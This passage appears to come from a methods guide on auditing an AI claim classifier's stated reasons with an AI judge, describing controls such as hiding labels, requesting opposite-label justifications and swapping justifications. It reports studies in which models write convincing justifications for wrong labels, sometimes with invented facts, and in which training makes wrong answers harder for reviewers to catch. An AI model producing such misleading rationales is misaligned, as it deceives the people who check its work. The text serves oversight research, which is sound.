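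As in any removal test, a label may also have changed because of a single word in the deleted sentence, and the 288 unchanged labels may rest on other evidence or be the classifier's default. The classifier may also have learned the answer in training. Without any evidence, GPT-5 correctly rejected 85 percent of Ghafoor and colleagues' claims, compared with 75 percent when it had the full study and a detailed prompt. However, all the claims were false, so a model that tends to reject health claims would also do well.

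The 45 points measure an average effect of deleting text, not a share of faithful items. Multiplying the 78.8 percent of sound reasons by 45 percent gives 35 percent, which is therefore meaningless as an estimate of how many correct labels were right for the right reason.

Scoring each explanation separately would not resolve this either. Dhaini and colleagues compared two measures, and about half the time an explanation counted as faithful on one and unfaithful on the other. Some of this disagreement comes from the cut-off, because they counted only the top quarter of scores on one measure as faithful.

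### Hiding the correct label from the judge

So far, the judge's input has shown that every label was correct, which may have made the judge lenient. To test this, the investigator runs the judge again without the correct label. The investigator also removes words such as "refuted" from the classifier's reason, because they can reveal its label.

Suppose the judge now passes 630 of the 900 reasons instead of 720. The audit suggests that only about 29 of the 720 reasons it passed before were bad, so at least 61 of the newly rejected reasons were probably sound. The judge has become stricter and, on these items, less accurate. The drop therefore doesn't show that knowing the label had led the judge to pass 90 bad reasons.

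But this comparison favours a lenient judge, because all 900 labels are right. The investigator should therefore include the 100 wrong labels in the second run and report their results separately. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, point out that if a model is right 90 percent of the time, so is a rater who accepts every answer. They sort answers into four groups, by whether the answer is correct and whether raters judged it correctly before seeing the justification. Their score is the raters' accuracy after seeing the justification, averaged across the four groups, and guessing gives 0.5.

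By this measure, more accurate models tended to give less helpful justifications, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Training can also make wrong answers harder to catch. After reading one small model's reasoning, raters caught 72 percent of the wrong arithmetic answers they had previously accepted. After the model was trained further on preferences, they caught only 60 percent. An investigator who retrains the classifier should therefore audit the judge again.

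Asking the judge whether the label influenced it is a poor substitute for this control. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges rarely acknowledge an irrelevant cue, even when it sharply changes their verdicts. Telling the judge to ignore the label may not work either. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), models solving problems relied more on an answer given in the prompt than on the reasoning beside it, even when warned.

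The judge still needs the document. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges on claims with and without their sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad items a judge flags and the share of good items it doesn't flag, where chance is 50 percent. The judges scored 57 to 59 percent without the source and 78 to 80 percent with it. A judge that can tell without the source whether a claim is true can also work out the hidden label, so this control works best on claims about obscure or invented subjects.

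### Asking for the opposite label

The next control tests whether the classifier can write an equally convincing case for a wrong label. The investigator takes 100 claims that the classifier labelled correctly, tells it to justify the opposite label, and gives the justifications to the judge, again without revealing the correct label. If the reference labels are right, none of these justifications can be sound.

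Suppose the classifier argues for the correct label anyway in 30 cases, and the judge passes 14 of the other 70, or 20 percent. With the label hidden, the judge passed 70 percent of the reasons for correct labels, so a pass is still some evidence that a reason is sound. If the judge had also passed 60 percent of the reasons for wrong labels, a pass would be very weak evidence.

Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, ran a version of this test on LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model that can fill in text in any order. Devasier assigned wrong labels to a set of real-world claims and had the model write the justifications. In 56 percent of cases, the justification supported the wrong label, mostly with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts. In the other 44 percent, it contradicted the assigned label and supported the correct one.

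Devasier then masked words such as "true" and "false" in these justifications and had the model use them to choose a label. It was right 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 97.1 percent with justifications written by people. A bad justification can therefore change the label as well as support it, at least in this one small model.

Justifications for wrong answers also persuade judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images without showing them the correct answers. The judges rejected 42.4 percent of wrong answers when they saw the answer alone, but only 29.7 percent when it came with an ordinary justification. Their rejection rate for correct answers also fell, from 23.3 to 12.6 percent. On average, justifications made the judges more willing to accept any answer but did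 not clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hides most of the increase in accepted wrong answers. The effect was largest in the open models, and two of the six proprietary models rejected more wrong answers with justifications than without.

Reasons can also shift a model's verdict the other way. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that language models rated an answer much less plausible when given reasons against it.

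Tu and colleagues argue that a model that can't work out the answer is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, so the investigator should first check that the judge can label the claims itself. This check helps but isn't enough. On a set of easy questions, Cai and colleagues' judges answered 93 percent correctly on their own, yet they rejected only 84 percent of deliberately wrong answers shown alone and 77 percent of those shown with a persuasive explanation.

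### Attaching another item's justification

A judge may also pass a justification because it sounds good, without checking it against the claim. To test this, the investigator pairs each claim with a justification that the classifier wrote for a different claim. Both claims should concern the same document and have the same label, since a justification about an unrelated subject would be too easy to reject. If the judge passes 8 of 100 such pairs, experts should read those 8, because one justification can sometimes support both claims.

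Cai and colleagues gave their judges reasoning from another question in the same field, such as medicine or charts. All 14 judges became more likely to reject answers, and they rejected correct answers 30.7 percentage points more often than when they saw no explanation. Generic text made them only slightly more likely to reject answers. So the judges noticed that the reasoning didn't fit. They would have been right to reject the reasoning if that was what they were judging, but their task was to judge the answer, which was still correct.

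*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) used the same control on a small classifier that identifies which of eight claims a rationale belongs to. With shuffled pairs, its accuracy was between 9 and 17 percent, close to the 12.5 percent expected by chance. This is weaker evidence of careful reading than it seems, because any program that looks only at the rationale, even superficially, will score at chance when the claim is random.

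Dhaini and colleagues swapped the explanations attached to worked examples in prompts. Accuracy was on average 4 to 10 points lower than with explanations that had scored well on faithfulness, depending on who or what wrote them. The models still answered many questions correctly, so part of an explanation's benefit may come from its format or general subject.

### From results to the next check

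To use the table below, the investigator needs removal results for all 1,000 items, including the 180 with rejected reasons and the 100 with wrong labels. A label counts as sensitive if it changes when the cited evidence is removed but stays the same after several deletions of uncited text. Each interpretation in the table is only the most likely one.

| Label | Reason | Sensitive to cited evidence? | Likeliest reading | Next check |
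|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Yes | The classifier used the cited evidence, probably as stated. | Reverse the meaning of the cited sentence but keep its key words. |
| Right | Sound | No | Other evidence, prior knowledge or a cue in the claim was enough. | Remove the whole document, then reword any suspected cue. |
| Right | Unsound | Yes | The classifier misread the cited passage or reacted to a word in it. | Reword the passage without changing its meaning. |
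| Right | Unsound | No | The label came from a cue, a default or a guess. | Repeat the unchanged input, then reword the claim. |
| Wrong | Sound | Yes | The reference label is wrong, or the document is false or incomplete. | Have experts label the claim from the document alone, then check the source. |
| Wrong | Sound | No | The reason supports the correct label, but the classifier didn't follow it. | Ask for the reason before the label. |
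| Wrong | Unsound | Yes | The classifier misread the evidence. | Restate the evidence in simpler sentences. |
| Wrong | Unsound | No | A cue, a default or a false belief outweighed the document. | Run the claim without the document and see whether the label stays the same. |
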